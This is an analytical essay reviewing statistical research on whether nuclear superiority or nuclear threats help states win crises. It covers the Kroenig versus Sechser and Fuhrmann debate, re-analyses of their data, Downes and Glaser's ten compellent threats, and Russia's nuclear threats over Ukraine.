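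Whitlark similarly objects that the Cuban evidence is mostly about brinkmanship. American officials deliberately used the risk of escalation, but Kroenig would need to show that they would have held back without their lead in warheads. This is a demanding standard, and Whitlark concedes that the evidence to meet it may not exist. The 1969 border conflict gives her a clearer counterexample, because China started the crisis despite having far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union. By Kroenig's own account, Mao Zedong agreed to talk once Chinese leaders believed that a nuclear strike might be imminent. The imbalance in warheads had existed from the start and had not been enough to make him talk, so the fear of attack seems to have changed his mind.

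### How the advantage is supposed to work

Kroenig finds that superiority helps a state, but he warns that it does so only by making the state willing to accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

The invented island dispute between Norland and Sudland shows how much building more warheads can raise the chance of an accidental war. Suppose that Sudland will now run a risk of up to 25 percent on a single turn before conceding, that neither side knows the other's limit, and that the risk again starts at 3 percent and rises by three points each turn. If Norland's limit is 18 percent, it concedes on the seventh turn, after six escalations with a combined 49 percent chance of an accidental war. If Norland builds enough warheads to raise its limit to 30 percent, Sudland concedes instead, on the tenth turn. Norland then gets the island if the dispute reaches that turn without a war, but the chance of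 an accidental war before then is 78 percent.

Real crises are surely less dangerous than that. But none of the 20 crises Kroenig studied ended in nuclear war, so his data include the victories that superior states won by taking risks but none of the disasters they risked.

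## Does the superiority result survive re-analysis?

In March 2013, within months of publishing his article, Kroenig defended its statistics in a debate with Sechser and Fuhrmann on the Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. Kroenig (2013) opened by calling his finding "strong and unambiguous". Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that he had reached it by combining inappropriate data with questionable methods. That May, Higgins and colleagues re-ran his main model in a draft paper and measured how much the problems mattered.

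Kroenig counted 14 wins for the superior side and four for the inferior side in his 20 crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann were therefore wrong in their early criticism that the two sides had prevailed at similar rates, as Kroenig (2013) argued in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*. It is harder to tell how easily chance could produce such a gap, and whether warheads or something else explains it.

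### Two rows for every pair

Sechser and Fuhrmann compare Kroenig's use of 52 rows for 26 pairs to an exit poll that doubles its reported sample size by listing each voter twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other.

Kroenig replied that scholars of crises normally analyze each participant separately. Both states in a crisis can achieve their goals, or neither can, and a single row per crisis would lose that information. This justifies using two rows per crisis, but the two rows still aren't independent evidence.

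A rough calculation, which is not from the published debate, shows how much this matters. Treating all 52 rows as independent gives p = 0.004 for the gap between 14 wins and four. Suppose instead that each of the 18 wins came from a different pair. The other eight pairs had no winner and favor neither side, so we can set them aside. If warheads made no difference, the state with more of them would win in about half of the remaining 18 pairs. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to four about 3 percent of the time, which gives p = 0.03.

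Even that is too generous, because the pairs are not independent. One Soviet decision over Berlin could determine the outcome of both the Soviet-American and Soviet-British pairs. Kroenig also counted by crisis, which avoids this problem. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55 percent), and at least one inferior state did so in four (20 percent). He called this strong support for his argument. But if these were 15 different crises, the coin-toss calculation gives p = 0.12, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

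Separate crises are also linked, because the same few states recur in them. The methods paper *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* warns that ignoring such links can make standard errors too small. It adds that most applied researchers have not changed their practice in response.

### Seventeen groups instead of 26

Kroenig used clustered standard errors, which require a label marking which rows belong together, but his label was faulty. It sorted the rows into 17 groups instead of the correct 26, one for each pair. Since the data cover 20 crises, at least one group must have mixed rows from different crises.

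Both sets of critics found the error. When Higgins and colleagues corrected the label and re-ran Kroenig's full model, the standard error on superiority grew by about 43 percent. The p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.039, which means that chance alone would produce such an association about once in 25 tries rather than once in 300. Kroenig said that the problem "in no way affects" his results. Sechser and Fuhrmann had conceded that his main finding survived the correction, but said that it became weaker.

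With only 26 groups, the standard error is still too small, because a pair that strongly influences the model pulls the model toward itself and so seems to fit better than it should. The usual software correction multiplies the variance by 26/25, which raises the standard error by only 2 percent. Higgins and colleagues used a stronger correction that enlarges each pair's errors according to its influence. It raised the standard error by roughly another 14 percent and p to 0.072. (The text of their draft gives 0.7198, but this is a misprint, as the accompanying figure has 0.07198.)

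| Version of Kroenig's full model | p for superiority | How often chance would do this |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.003 | About 1 time in 300 |
| Pairs grouped correctly | 0.039 | About 1 time in 25 |
| Stronger small-sample correction added | 0.072 | About 1 time in 14 |

These steps change the uncertainty around the estimated effect of superiority, but not the estimate itself. After the last step, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about twice the estimate, so the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

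Higgins and colleagues seem to put too much weight on the p-value of 0.072 being above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Anyone who found 0.039 persuasive should not find 0.072 worthless. Still, a result this uncertain is not "strong and unambiguous", and 0.072 is probably too low. Higgins and colleagues note that even their stronger correction tends to understate the uncertainty, and that the method statisticians recommend instead breaks down on a data set this small. Sechser and Fuhrmann add that textbooks advise having roughly 100 observations for models of this kind.

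Kroenig says he began the research expecting to find that superiority did not matter, changed his mind when he saw the correlation, and then spent several months working out an explanation for it. The crises that prompted the theory therefore can't serve as an independent test of it. The p-values are also calculated on the assumption that the researcher chose the test before looking at the data.

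### Taking cases out

Kroenig reported that his finding did not depend on any single crisis. Higgins and colleagues repeated this check with the pairs grouped correctly, removing one crisis at a time. With the usual, weaker correction, removing any one of several crises, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the Nicaraguan dispute of 1984, made superiority statistically insignificant. With the stronger correction, superiority was significant only when they removed the war in Angola. They could not run the check with Able Archer removed because the model did not produce a stable answer.

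Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because if p starts at 0.039, removing almost any supporting case can push it past 0.05. But a reader who doubts whether one or two of these episodes were nuclear crises also has reason to doubt the finding.

Kroenig leaves out allies' arsenals, which can work against his theory but worked in its favor in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961. Sechser and Fuhrmann consider that crisis a Soviet victory over an alliance with far more warheads. In Kroenig's data, the Soviet Union also beat Britain and France, which had small arsenals or none, so the crisis adds several rows that support his theory even though, on their reading, the outcome contradicts it. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

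Kroenig called this the strongest of their criticisms but thought the remedy unreasonable. At Suez in 1956, Britain and France were acting against American wishes, and President Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw, so it would be absurd to credit Britain with the American arsenal. He also asked why the two countries would have built their own weapons if they could count on their ally's.

Allied arsenals should not be pooled in every case, given Suez, or ignored in every case, given Berlin. Kroenig preferred to drop the states that had a nuclear-armed protector, and he reported that his core findings held when he did so. But when Higgins and colleagues dropped Britain and France and grouped the pairs correctly, superiority was no longer statistically significant under either correction. This may be partly because fewer cases remained. Even so, the check Kroenig used to answer the alliance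 objection no longer supports him.

### Warheads or armies?

Kroenig's data also make it hard to separate the effect of Norland's warheads from that of its army, and better standard errors could not fix this. A researcher would need to compare Norland with a state that had an equally strong army but fewer warheads than its opponent, and the data contain almost no such states. In 24 of the 26 pairs, the state with more warheads was also stronger conventionally. The two exceptions are the US-Soviet pairs in the Angola and Afghanistan crises.

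Adding the type of government removes even these exceptions. If we know whether a state in the data was conventionally stronger than its opponent and how democratic it was, we can tell without error whether it had more warheads. Many of the states with nuclear superiority were democracies with stronger conventional forces, and we have nothing to compare them with because no conventionally stronger democracy had the smaller arsenal.

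A regression will still produce an estimate by extrapolating. Kroenig measured conventional strength as a state's share of the pair's combined capabilities and assumed that each equal increase in the share adds the same amount to the score. The model uses that assumption to estimate the expected effect of conventional strength, then attributes the remainder to warheads. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated effect of warheads is wrong too, and two unusual pairs are too few to reveal the mistake.

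Higgins and colleagues tested this by replacing the state's share of the pair's conventional capabilities with a yes-or-no measure of whether that share was more than half. With the pairs grouped correctly and the usual correction applied, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383.

The new measure of armies is nearly identical to the measure of warheads, so the model can barely separate their effects, and a high p-value was almost guaranteed. The result therefore does not show that warheads are useless. The new measure also treats a state with 51 percent of the capabilities like one with 90 percent, but Kroenig had simplified warheads to a yes or no in the same way, and he gave no strong theoretical reason for treating armies differently. If such a minor choice decides whether the effect is significant, the crisis data do not settle whether warheads matter.

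The overlap also weakens one of Kroenig's replies. He found that a conventional advantage helps among all states but found no such effect among nuclear-armed ones. He thought this made sense because conventional forces may matter less between nuclear powers. That could be true, but the effect may also exist without the model being able to separate it from the effect of having more warheads, since the same states nearly always had both advantages.

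Higgins and colleagues also replaced Kroenig's yes-or-no outcome with three levels: defeat, compromise or stalemate, and victory. Using the outcomes as the ICB coders had originally recorded them, they found that superiority was not significant at the 5 percent level. Kroenig had altered some of those outcomes, so this test changes both the scale and the data, and its result can't be attributed to the new scale alone. They also proposed recoding several disputed cases and used a simulation to show that even slight confidence in these changes would be enough to undo the superiority result.

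### Forces that can survive an attack

When Higgins and colleagues varied the model and the data, their results for second-strike capability changed much less than their results for superiority. States with a second-strike capability were more likely to win, and the association was significant at the 5 percent level in all but two versions. In those two, p was between 0.05 and 0.10. Superiority was not significant at the 5 percent level in any version.

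They explain this with a variation on Kroenig's theory. If leaders fear all sizable nuclear attacks about equally, as Glaser's argument implies, extra warheads do not strengthen a state's resolve. But a state whose arsenal an enemy could destroy has more to fear from escalation, so it should back down sooner.

The finding has much the same weaknesses as the one it is meant to replace. It comes from the same 26 pairs, and states with secure forces probably had other advantages that would be hard to separate out statistically. Higgins and colleagues call the finding tentative and urge "extreme caution" about drawing conclusions from so few crises. They decline to convert their estimates into probabilities of victory because some of the confidence intervals run from almost no effect to an increase of more than 80 percent.

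The finding also contradicts Kroenig less than the title *Survivability not Superiority* implies. In his later reply to reviewers in the forum by Goldgeier and colleagues, Kroenig defines superiority as being less vulnerable to nuclear war than the opponent, and says warhead counts are only a convenient measure of it. By that definition, a state with a secure arsenal is superior to one without. If the second-strike finding is right, it weakens the case for building thousands of extra warheads, but it still suggests that some nuclear advantages matter in a crisis.

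### The debate since 2013

Kroenig's general defense was that his critics set an unrealistic standard. Researchers can't assign warheads to countries at random, and nobody should want there to be thousands of nuclear crises to study. He argued that on an important question, a best answer is worth having even if a perfect one is impossible. That is fair, but his published standard errors understated the uncertainty in his answer.

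No later study seems to have settled whether the superiority result holds. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical results on superiority as conflicting. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) then found an advantage only between arsenals of similar size.

The 2026 Stimson Center paper rejects the statistical approach altogether and offers no new test. It calls treating crises as interchangeable data points "a categorical error", because the circumstances of October 1962 will never recur. But if 20 crises are too different from one another to support a general claim, the same objection applies to the paper's own conclusion, drawn from four crises, that superiority could frighten adversaries but could not compel them.

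## Do threats by nuclear-armed states compel?

Sechser and Fuhrmann could study far more events than Kroenig because they compared threats by nuclear states with threats by non-nuclear states. Challengers sometimes issued a threat jointly, so the 210 episodes in the MCT data produce 242 directed dyads. Nuclear-armed states were the challengers in 49 of these, or about 20 percent.

*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, notes that governments should judge the danger of nuclear weapons spreading differently if the bomb adds little to its owner's coercive power. A new nuclear state would then be less able to bully its neighbors. But Downes and Glaser point out that it could still deter an opponent from using nuclear weapons, and so be more willing to send in its army.

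### Nuclear challengers do no better

A threat succeeds in this analysis only if the target meets every demand and the challenger doesn't have to use force. The Soviet demand that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms in 1968 counts as a failure because the Czechoslovak government complied only after Soviet military action. About three threats in ten succeed by this standard.

Sechser and Fuhrmann returned to the data behind their 2013 result in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, which gives the main numbers:

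| Comparison | Nuclear challengers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All threats, raw success rate | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has a nuclear monopoly, raw success rate | 16% | 33% |
| All threats, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Target has no nuclear weapons, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors, including conventional power, the two states' history of conflict, the stakes and whether the challenger made a show of force.

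Sechser and Fuhrmann also measured the nuclear advantage in four other ways: the number of warheads the challenger had, whether it had more than the target, the ratio between the two arsenals, and the difference between them. The ratio is the same for two warheads against one as for 20,000 against 10,000, so they used the difference as well. None of the four measures was associated with a significantly higher chance of success. The result also held when they looked only at threats after 1945, when they allowed the challenger to use limited force with fewer than 100 deaths, and when they counted partial compliance as success.

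Chance alone is unlikely to be hiding a large advantage for nuclear challengers. The raw gap between 20 and 32 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 25 points in favor of non-nuclear challengers to about one point in favor of nuclear ones. That rough calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each dyad as independent. The ten nuclear successes come from only seven crises. The Bosnian Serbs' withdrawal of heavy artillery from around Sarajevo in 1994 counts as three successes because the United States, Britain and France all demanded it. The failures contain similar repeats, and Downes and Glaser reduce the data to 39 separate cases.

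Nuclear challengers did worse, which is odd because hardly anyone thinks that building a bomb weakens a state's threats. The gap suggests that nuclear states make different kinds of threats, perhaps with demands that are harder to meet. That difference could make nuclear weapons look like a handicap even if they give a real advantage.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for such a difference in the stakes and found one, but in the wrong direction to explain the gap. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or who would govern a country, against 72 percent of other states' demands. They also point to cases in which the target had little to lose by complying. North Korea, for example, could have returned the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship it had captured in 1968, without weakening its defenses. This is useful evidence, but the subject of a demand is a crude guide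 to how much the two sides care. The United States' 2001 demand that Afghanistan's Taliban government hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda concerned neither territory nor who would govern, yet it came weeks after al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people.

### What the list of threats can test

The tests of arsenal size provide very little evidence about confrontations between nuclear powers. *Standoffs* lists 51 threats by nuclear states (it counts 49 elsewhere), and only seven had a nuclear-armed target. Three of those seven succeeded: the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez, the American threat over the missiles in Cuba, and an American threat in 1970 over the Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos. Seven of the other 44 succeeded. In nearly all 51, the challenger had more warheads than the target, so having more warheads is almost the same variable as having any. The data are much better suited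 to testing whether a nuclear monopoly helps.

Six of the 44 are also poor tests of a monopoly. They are South African demands on neighboring countries in the 1980s, mostly to stop supporting the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. South Africa did not acknowledge having nuclear weapons until 1993, and a secret arsenal is unlikely to frighten anyone. But removing these six raises the success rate under monopoly only from 16 to 18 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

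Brinkmanship theory predicts that nuclear states will make shows of force more often, since they have less to fear from escalation. In the MCT data, nuclear challengers made a show of force in 78 percent of their threats and other challengers in 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. States with a nuclear monopoly did so in 75 percent of their threats, the same rate as all other challengers. This is some evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons make states bolder, but a show of force can be as modest as a troop exercise, so the measure can't show whether nuclear states took more *nuclear* risk.

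### Most of these threats were not nuclear

In 1999 President Clinton threatened Serbia over ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. As far as Sechser and Fuhrmann know, no senior American official suggested using nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Belgrade expected a nuclear attack. Their data still include the episode as a failed threat by a nuclear state, along with the American demands in 1979 that Iran release the embassy hostages and in 1989 that Manuel Noriega give up power in Panama.

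Sechser and Fuhrmann deliberately included such cases to test the claim that nuclear weapons give leverage even when nobody mentions them. Henry Kissinger, for example, wrote in 1956 that "overt threats have become unnecessary" because every calculation of risk would have to include the Soviet arsenal. The fair way to test that claim is to examine all the threats that nuclear states make, and the results gave it little support. But those results can't show what happens when a state threatens to use the bomb.

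Downes and Glaser searched the data and found nuclear threats in only six of the 50 dyads they attribute to nuclear challengers, and no nuclear signaling at all in the other 44. By their count, only 6 percent of the cases in Beardsley and Asal's study and 17 percent of those in Kroenig's contain a nuclear compellent threat. All of these studies mainly measure what happens to states that own nuclear weapons, so treating them as evidence about nuclear blackmail goes well beyond the data.

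Sechser and Fuhrmann's book examines 19 episodes in which a state may have tried nuclear coercion, and its case studies treat most of the compellent ones as failures. In some, the target did not believe the threat. In others, it misread or missed the signal, which is a problem for brinkmanship theory because a state can't raise the pressure on an opponent that hasn't noticed the threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats had some success in Cuba in 1962 and on the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, though they call the second success "feeble".

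Downes and Glaser think the book understates the importance of these two exceptions. Excluding the deterrent threats and the cases without a real nuclear threat leaves only about half a dozen of the 19. Two successes in about six threats are harder to dismiss as flukes than two in 50.

### Ten threats since 1945

For Downes and Glaser, a nuclear compellent threat needs both a demand that the target change the status quo and a threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refuses. Either part can be tacit. A government can put its bombers on alert without saying why, and a target can know what its opponent wants from earlier negotiations. They found ten such threats in nine cases:

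| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Nuclear threat | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Truman's warning of more attacks after Hiroshima | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Letters mentioning "rocket weapons" | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | About 20 nuclear tests; nuclear missiles moved to East Germany | No |
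| 1961 | Same as 1958 | Same as 1958 | About 50 nuclear tests | No |
| 1962 | United States to the Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Second-highest military alert | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | Practice bombing of mock Chinese nuclear sites | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | Asking other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike | Yes |
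| October 1969 | United States to the Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Worldwide nuclear alert | No |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Warning about two nuclear powers clashing in Egypt | No |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorism; hand over 20 suspects | Missile movements and a missile test | No |

This list comes from a draft dated January 2024. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), appeared in *Security Studies*. Its abstract keeps the main argument, which distinguishes threats that surprise the target from threats that follow a long escalation, but omits the count of ten and the success rate.

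All the successes are open to argument. Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had invaded Japanese-held Manchuria in the meantime, and historians still dispute which event mattered more. Downes and Glaser conclude only that the atomic bombings played a significant part. Japan is also an unusual case because the United States destroyed two of its cities with atomic bombs before it surrendered. In Cuba, both sides made concessions. The second threat of 1969 is not a success in the MCT data, but Downes and Glaser count it as one because China returned to the talks, although it conceded nothing there.

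Several of the failures were hardly serious attempts. In October 1969 Richard Nixon wanted the Soviets, but not the American public, to notice his nuclear alert, and he kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff. He also didn't link it clearly to Vietnam, so Moscow had to guess what he wanted. The threat to Egypt in 1973 was a single veiled sentence in a note to President Anwar Sadat, and a Soviet official later recalled, at second hand, that Sadat had called the accompanying alert "cheap blackmail". At Suez, the Soviet Union threatened countries that its nuclear forces could not yet reach. Britain and France withdrew, which counts as a success in the MCT data, but nearly all scholars credit American economic pressure.

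The most famous case that Downes and Glaser exclude is Korea. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later claimed that a nuclear threat had brought China to terms in 1953, but none of the ways Washington supposedly delivered it holds up to scrutiny, so the case is left out. Downes and Glaser also exclude threats meant to push an ally into helping, such as Israel's nuclear signals to the United States in 1973, and all purely deterrent threats.

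Scholars who define nuclear threats differently count different numbers of them. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich 2026) contrasts two scholars' counts. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. Richard Betts, who counted any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used, found at least five American cases, including ones in 1973 and 1980. Downes and Glaser count two American threats in Bundy's period, involving Vietnam and Egypt, and say both barely qualify.

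### What three out of ten can show

Three successes in ten is a rate of 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 60 percent. Ten threats would produce three or fewer successes about one time in six if the true success rate were 50 percent, and three or more about as often if it were 15 percent. Ten cases are therefore too few to show whether nuclear threats usually fail or work about half the time.

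The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the ten threats as random draws from a larger set. They are supposed to be the complete list, and they are closely connected. The Soviet Union made five of them, three under Nikita Khrushchev, who never followed through and may have taught his opponents to ignore him.

A few judgements about individual cases can change the success rate as much as chance could. If Japan surrendered because of the Soviet invasion and China's return to talks doesn't count, Cuba is the only success and the rate is 10 percent. If Korea is instead added as a success and the two weakest American threats are dropped, the rate is four in nine, or 44 percent.

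The 30 percent and the 32 percent for non-nuclear challengers use different standards of success, so their closeness doesn't show that nuclear threats work about as well as ordinary ones. Downes and Glaser ask whether the nuclear threat plausibly contributed to compliance, while Sechser and Fuhrmann require full compliance without force. Japan would not count by the stricter standard, since the United States was already bombing it. States also probably turn to nuclear threats in unusually difficult disputes, after ordinary pressure has failed.

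The list is more useful against absolute claims. Sechser and Fuhrmann write in their book that "nuclear blackmail does not work". One convincing success is enough to refute that as a universal rule, and in August 1969 Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to order people and industry evacuated from big cities. Seven failures in ten also refute any claim that a nuclear threat reliably gets results.

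### Russia's threats over Ukraine

The MCT data end in 2001, and Downes and Glaser found no nuclear compellent threat after the India–Pakistan crisis of 2001–02. They classify the exchanges between the United States and North Korea in 2013, 2016 and 2017 as deterrence. Russia's war in Ukraine is the largest new source of evidence, but the conclusions drawn from it depend largely on what counts as a threat.

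The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 24, 2022, and December 17, 2024. Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks only one was serious. He distinguishes four things that journalists tend to lump together. An allusion reminds people that a state has nuclear weapons. A gesture is a visible action, such as a televised missile exercise, that may have no military purpose. A preparation makes the weapons readier to use. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that a state may soon use nuclear weapons unless an opponent does or refrains from doing something. Perkovich classifies nearly everything Russia did as allusion or gesture, including the episode involving its nuclear forces three days after the invasion.

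The exception came in September and October 2022, when Ukrainian forces were routing the Russians around Kharkiv and Kherson. On September 21 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if its territorial integrity was in danger, and that he was not bluffing. US intelligence agencies had intercepted Russian military communications, and they told President Biden that the chance of nuclear use could be as high as 50 percent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt.

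According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia combined force, information warfare and implicit nuclear threats to coerce Ukraine and deter the West. The attempts at coercion and deterrence had different results.

Moscow mainly wanted Western governments to stay out of the war. Putin announced the invasion with a warning that the consequences of resisting Russia would be "such as you have never seen in your entire history". By the end of 2024 no NATO government had sent its army to fight, which is consistent with successful deterrence. But they might have stayed out anyway, since even a conventional war with Russia would have been terrible. The warnings also didn't stop them from arming Ukraine. Some commentators think fear of nuclear war made Western governments send less than Ukraine needed to win, and that Putin was bluffing all along. Perkovich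 doesn't try to settle whether the warnings worked, because knowing why a government held back is so hard.

Russia tried to compel Ukraine to give up territory and its hope of joining NATO. It relied mainly on its army, and Ukraine fought on. The September threat is harder to classify. Putin phrased it as a deterrent threat to protect Russian territory, but nine days later Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson. The threat was meant to deter an attack if those regions were Russian, but to compel Ukraine to abandon part of its own country if they were Ukrainian.

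Ukraine did not stop. In late October Putin denied any need to use nuclear weapons, and in November Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson. The threat appears to have failed, but that doesn't prove it was a bluff, because the danger to Crimea that worried American intelligence never materialized. Later attacks went further. In June 2025, Ukraine's security services launched a strike with attack drones they had hidden in trucks near several air bases deep inside Russia, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay on the website Kritik Bakis.

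The war also somewhat supports Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that using nuclear weapons for gain would do a state heavy political damage. In November 2022 the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, declared even the threat of nuclear use "inadmissible". Perkovich reports that Putin and other officials several times mentioned the international condemnation that would follow.

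In their 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser treated a Russian nuclear compellent threat as a future possibility. They doubted that Russia's nuclear superiority would guarantee success against a country that had already resisted an invasion by a nuclear power, though they thought such a threat might win limited concessions. Russia's 2022 threat arguably counts already. Downes and Glaser included Berlin and the India–Pakistan crisis, where the nuclear statements were deterrent, because the challenger was also making demands and taking visible steps with its nuclear forces. If Russia's conduct in 2022 meets the same standard, it adds one more failure and the success rate falls to three in eleven, or 27 percent.

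## Why did two studies in the same journal issue reach opposite conclusions?

The January 2013 issue of the political science journal *International Organization* included an article by Kroenig and another by Sechser and Fuhrmann. Kroenig concluded that nuclear superiority wins crises, while Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. Both articles use statistics about past confrontations, but their designs differ in almost every important way.

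| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases enter | 20 crises, 1945–2001, with nuclear weapons on both sides | 210 episodes of compellent threats, 1918–2001, mostly by non-nuclear states |
| What counts as success | The state achieved its basic goals, by whatever means | The target met every demand and the challenger did not use force |
| Who is compared | Nuclear powers with more warheads than the opponent, and those with fewer | Challengers with nuclear weapons, and challengers without |
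| Deterrence | Mixed with compellence | Left out |

Only seven of the nuclear states' threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data targeted a nuclear-armed state. The two articles therefore share at most seven confrontations, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's result comes almost entirely from cases that Kroenig's main analysis excludes.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Roadmap for Part II*, describe two ways to test whether nuclear weapons give leverage. One is to study serious nuclear crises and see whether the weapons helped a state get a better settlement. The other is to compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. The first method can't show what having nuclear weapons adds when every state in the sample has them, and the second shows little about the value of a larger arsenal.

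### One war, two scores

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States demanded that it leave, massed troops in Saudi Arabia and won United Nations backing for a deadline of January 15, 1991. Iraq stayed, and a US-led coalition began bombing two days after the deadline. By the end of February, the coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

The Gulf War is an American victory in the ICB data because the United States achieved its basic goal, but a failed threat in the MCT data because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until the coalition attacked. Both scores are correct. The ICB data is the right one for studying whether states get what they want, and the MCT data for studying whether threats work.

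The Gulf War is not among Kroenig's 26 pairs, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Crises like it enter only when he widens the sample to 709 dyads. The scoring could make a large difference there, because a state with a strong army can turn a refusal into a victory by fighting. The ICB coders give the state credit for that victory, while Sechser counts the refusal as a failure. Nuclear powers tend to have strong armies, so they would look more successful in crisis data than in threat data even if their nuclear weapons made no difference in either.

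In a letter that January, President George H. W. Bush also made a deterrent threat, warning Saddam Hussein not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to the oil fields but did not use chemical weapons. Sechser's list excludes deterrent threats by design, and the ICB outcome combines them with everything else that happened in the crisis.

### The 2013 exchange

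Kroenig opened the debate on the Duck of Minerva blog by attacking the MCT data. He invoked "convergent validity", the principle that a new measure should agree with established ones. Scholars had used the ICB data for decades, whereas the MCT data were new and produced results he called "bizarre". In Sechser and Fuhrmann's published table, the only factor consistently associated with success was a show of force. The results in their online appendix seemed even stranger, because threats appeared less likely to work if the challenger had nuclear weapons or the stronger conventional forces, and more likely to work if the target had nuclear weapons. Kroenig thought scholars should stop using the MCT data.

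These patterns were weaker than he suggested. In the comments under his post, he said that the challenger's nuclear weapons were a statistically significant handicap in 10 of 29 models. He also counted seven models in which conventional strength was a significant handicap, but a reader who checked the appendix found only one in 69 at the usual significance threshold.

Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that researchers should judge data by how it was collected, and that Kroenig was using his theory to decide which data to reject. Their argument was stronger, because agreement with the ICB data is a fair test only if the two lists measure the same thing, and the Gulf War shows that they don't.

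Their explanation of the odd results was less convincing. They said leaders of weak states often resist powerful challengers to protect their reputations or their position at home. Kroenig answered that powerful states have reputations and domestic politics too.

Strong states may demand more than weak ones. Suppose Norland could take 70 percent of a disputed island by force, so it demands 80 percent and gets it half the time. When the target refuses, Norland fights and takes 70. A weaker challenger that could take only 10 percent by force demands 20 and also gets it half the time. When refused, it fights and takes 10. Both threats succeed equally often, but Norland ends up with 75 percent of the island on average and the weaker state with 15. A study of success rates would find no advantage from strength. Kroenig's measure has the same problem, because a state with more ambitious goals is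 less likely to achieve them all. Neither article measures how much each side obtained.

Sechser and Fuhrmann in turn objected that many of Kroenig's crises involved no coercion. In the Congo in 1964, the United States flew in Belgian paratroopers, who rescued hostages from rebels backed by the Soviet Union. The Soviets denounced the operation but conceded nothing, and the United States had made no demands of them. Kroenig's data still record the crisis as an American victory over the Soviet Union.

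Kroenig replied that the line between deterrence and compellence was too hard to draw to base a data set on it. In the Cuban missile crisis, whether Kennedy was defending the status quo or trying to change it depends on whether the status quo is dated before or after the missiles arrived. If scholars can't settle this for the most carefully studied nuclear crisis, they will struggle with the others. He therefore preferred to examine every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

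Sechser's rule settles the coding. The threat was compellent because the Soviet Union had to remove something. Kroenig is right, though, that the label reveals little about which government believed it was defending its rights, and that belief may affect how much risk it will run. His solution avoids doubtful classifications, but as a result he can't tell whether superiority helps states make gains or only prevent losses. It also doesn't deal with the Congo example, which was neither deterrence nor compellence.

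### Did nuclear weapons matter in these crises at all?

In 2014 H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians, hosted a second round of the debate. Francis Gavin, a historian of nuclear strategy then at MIT, criticized both articles. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser (2014) replied together in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security*, but they were united only on method. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014) held to their original conclusion in *Nuclear Weapons Are (Still) Poor Instruments of Blackmail*.

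Gavin's main complaint in *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (2014) was that the two studies' method could not explain what he considered the most dangerous nuclear crisis in history, the Soviet-American standoff of 1958 to 1962. He treated it as a single struggle, whereas Kroenig's data divide it into separate crises over Berlin and Cuba. He took little comfort from the claim that the method could explain far less important confrontations, over places like Haiti or El Salvador, where it was unclear whether having nuclear weapons had played any role. He also doubted that scholars could agree on when a crisis becomes nuclear.

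Gavin also questioned whether average effects are the right thing to look for. A researcher studying smoking and cancer needs the average effect across many smokers, and can estimate it from far more than 52 or 210 cases. With nuclear crises, Gavin worried about the outliers, because a single one could kill millions of people. In his July 2014 summary of the debate, *What new academic research can teach us about nuclear weapons*, he wrote that neither study had come close to proving its claim.

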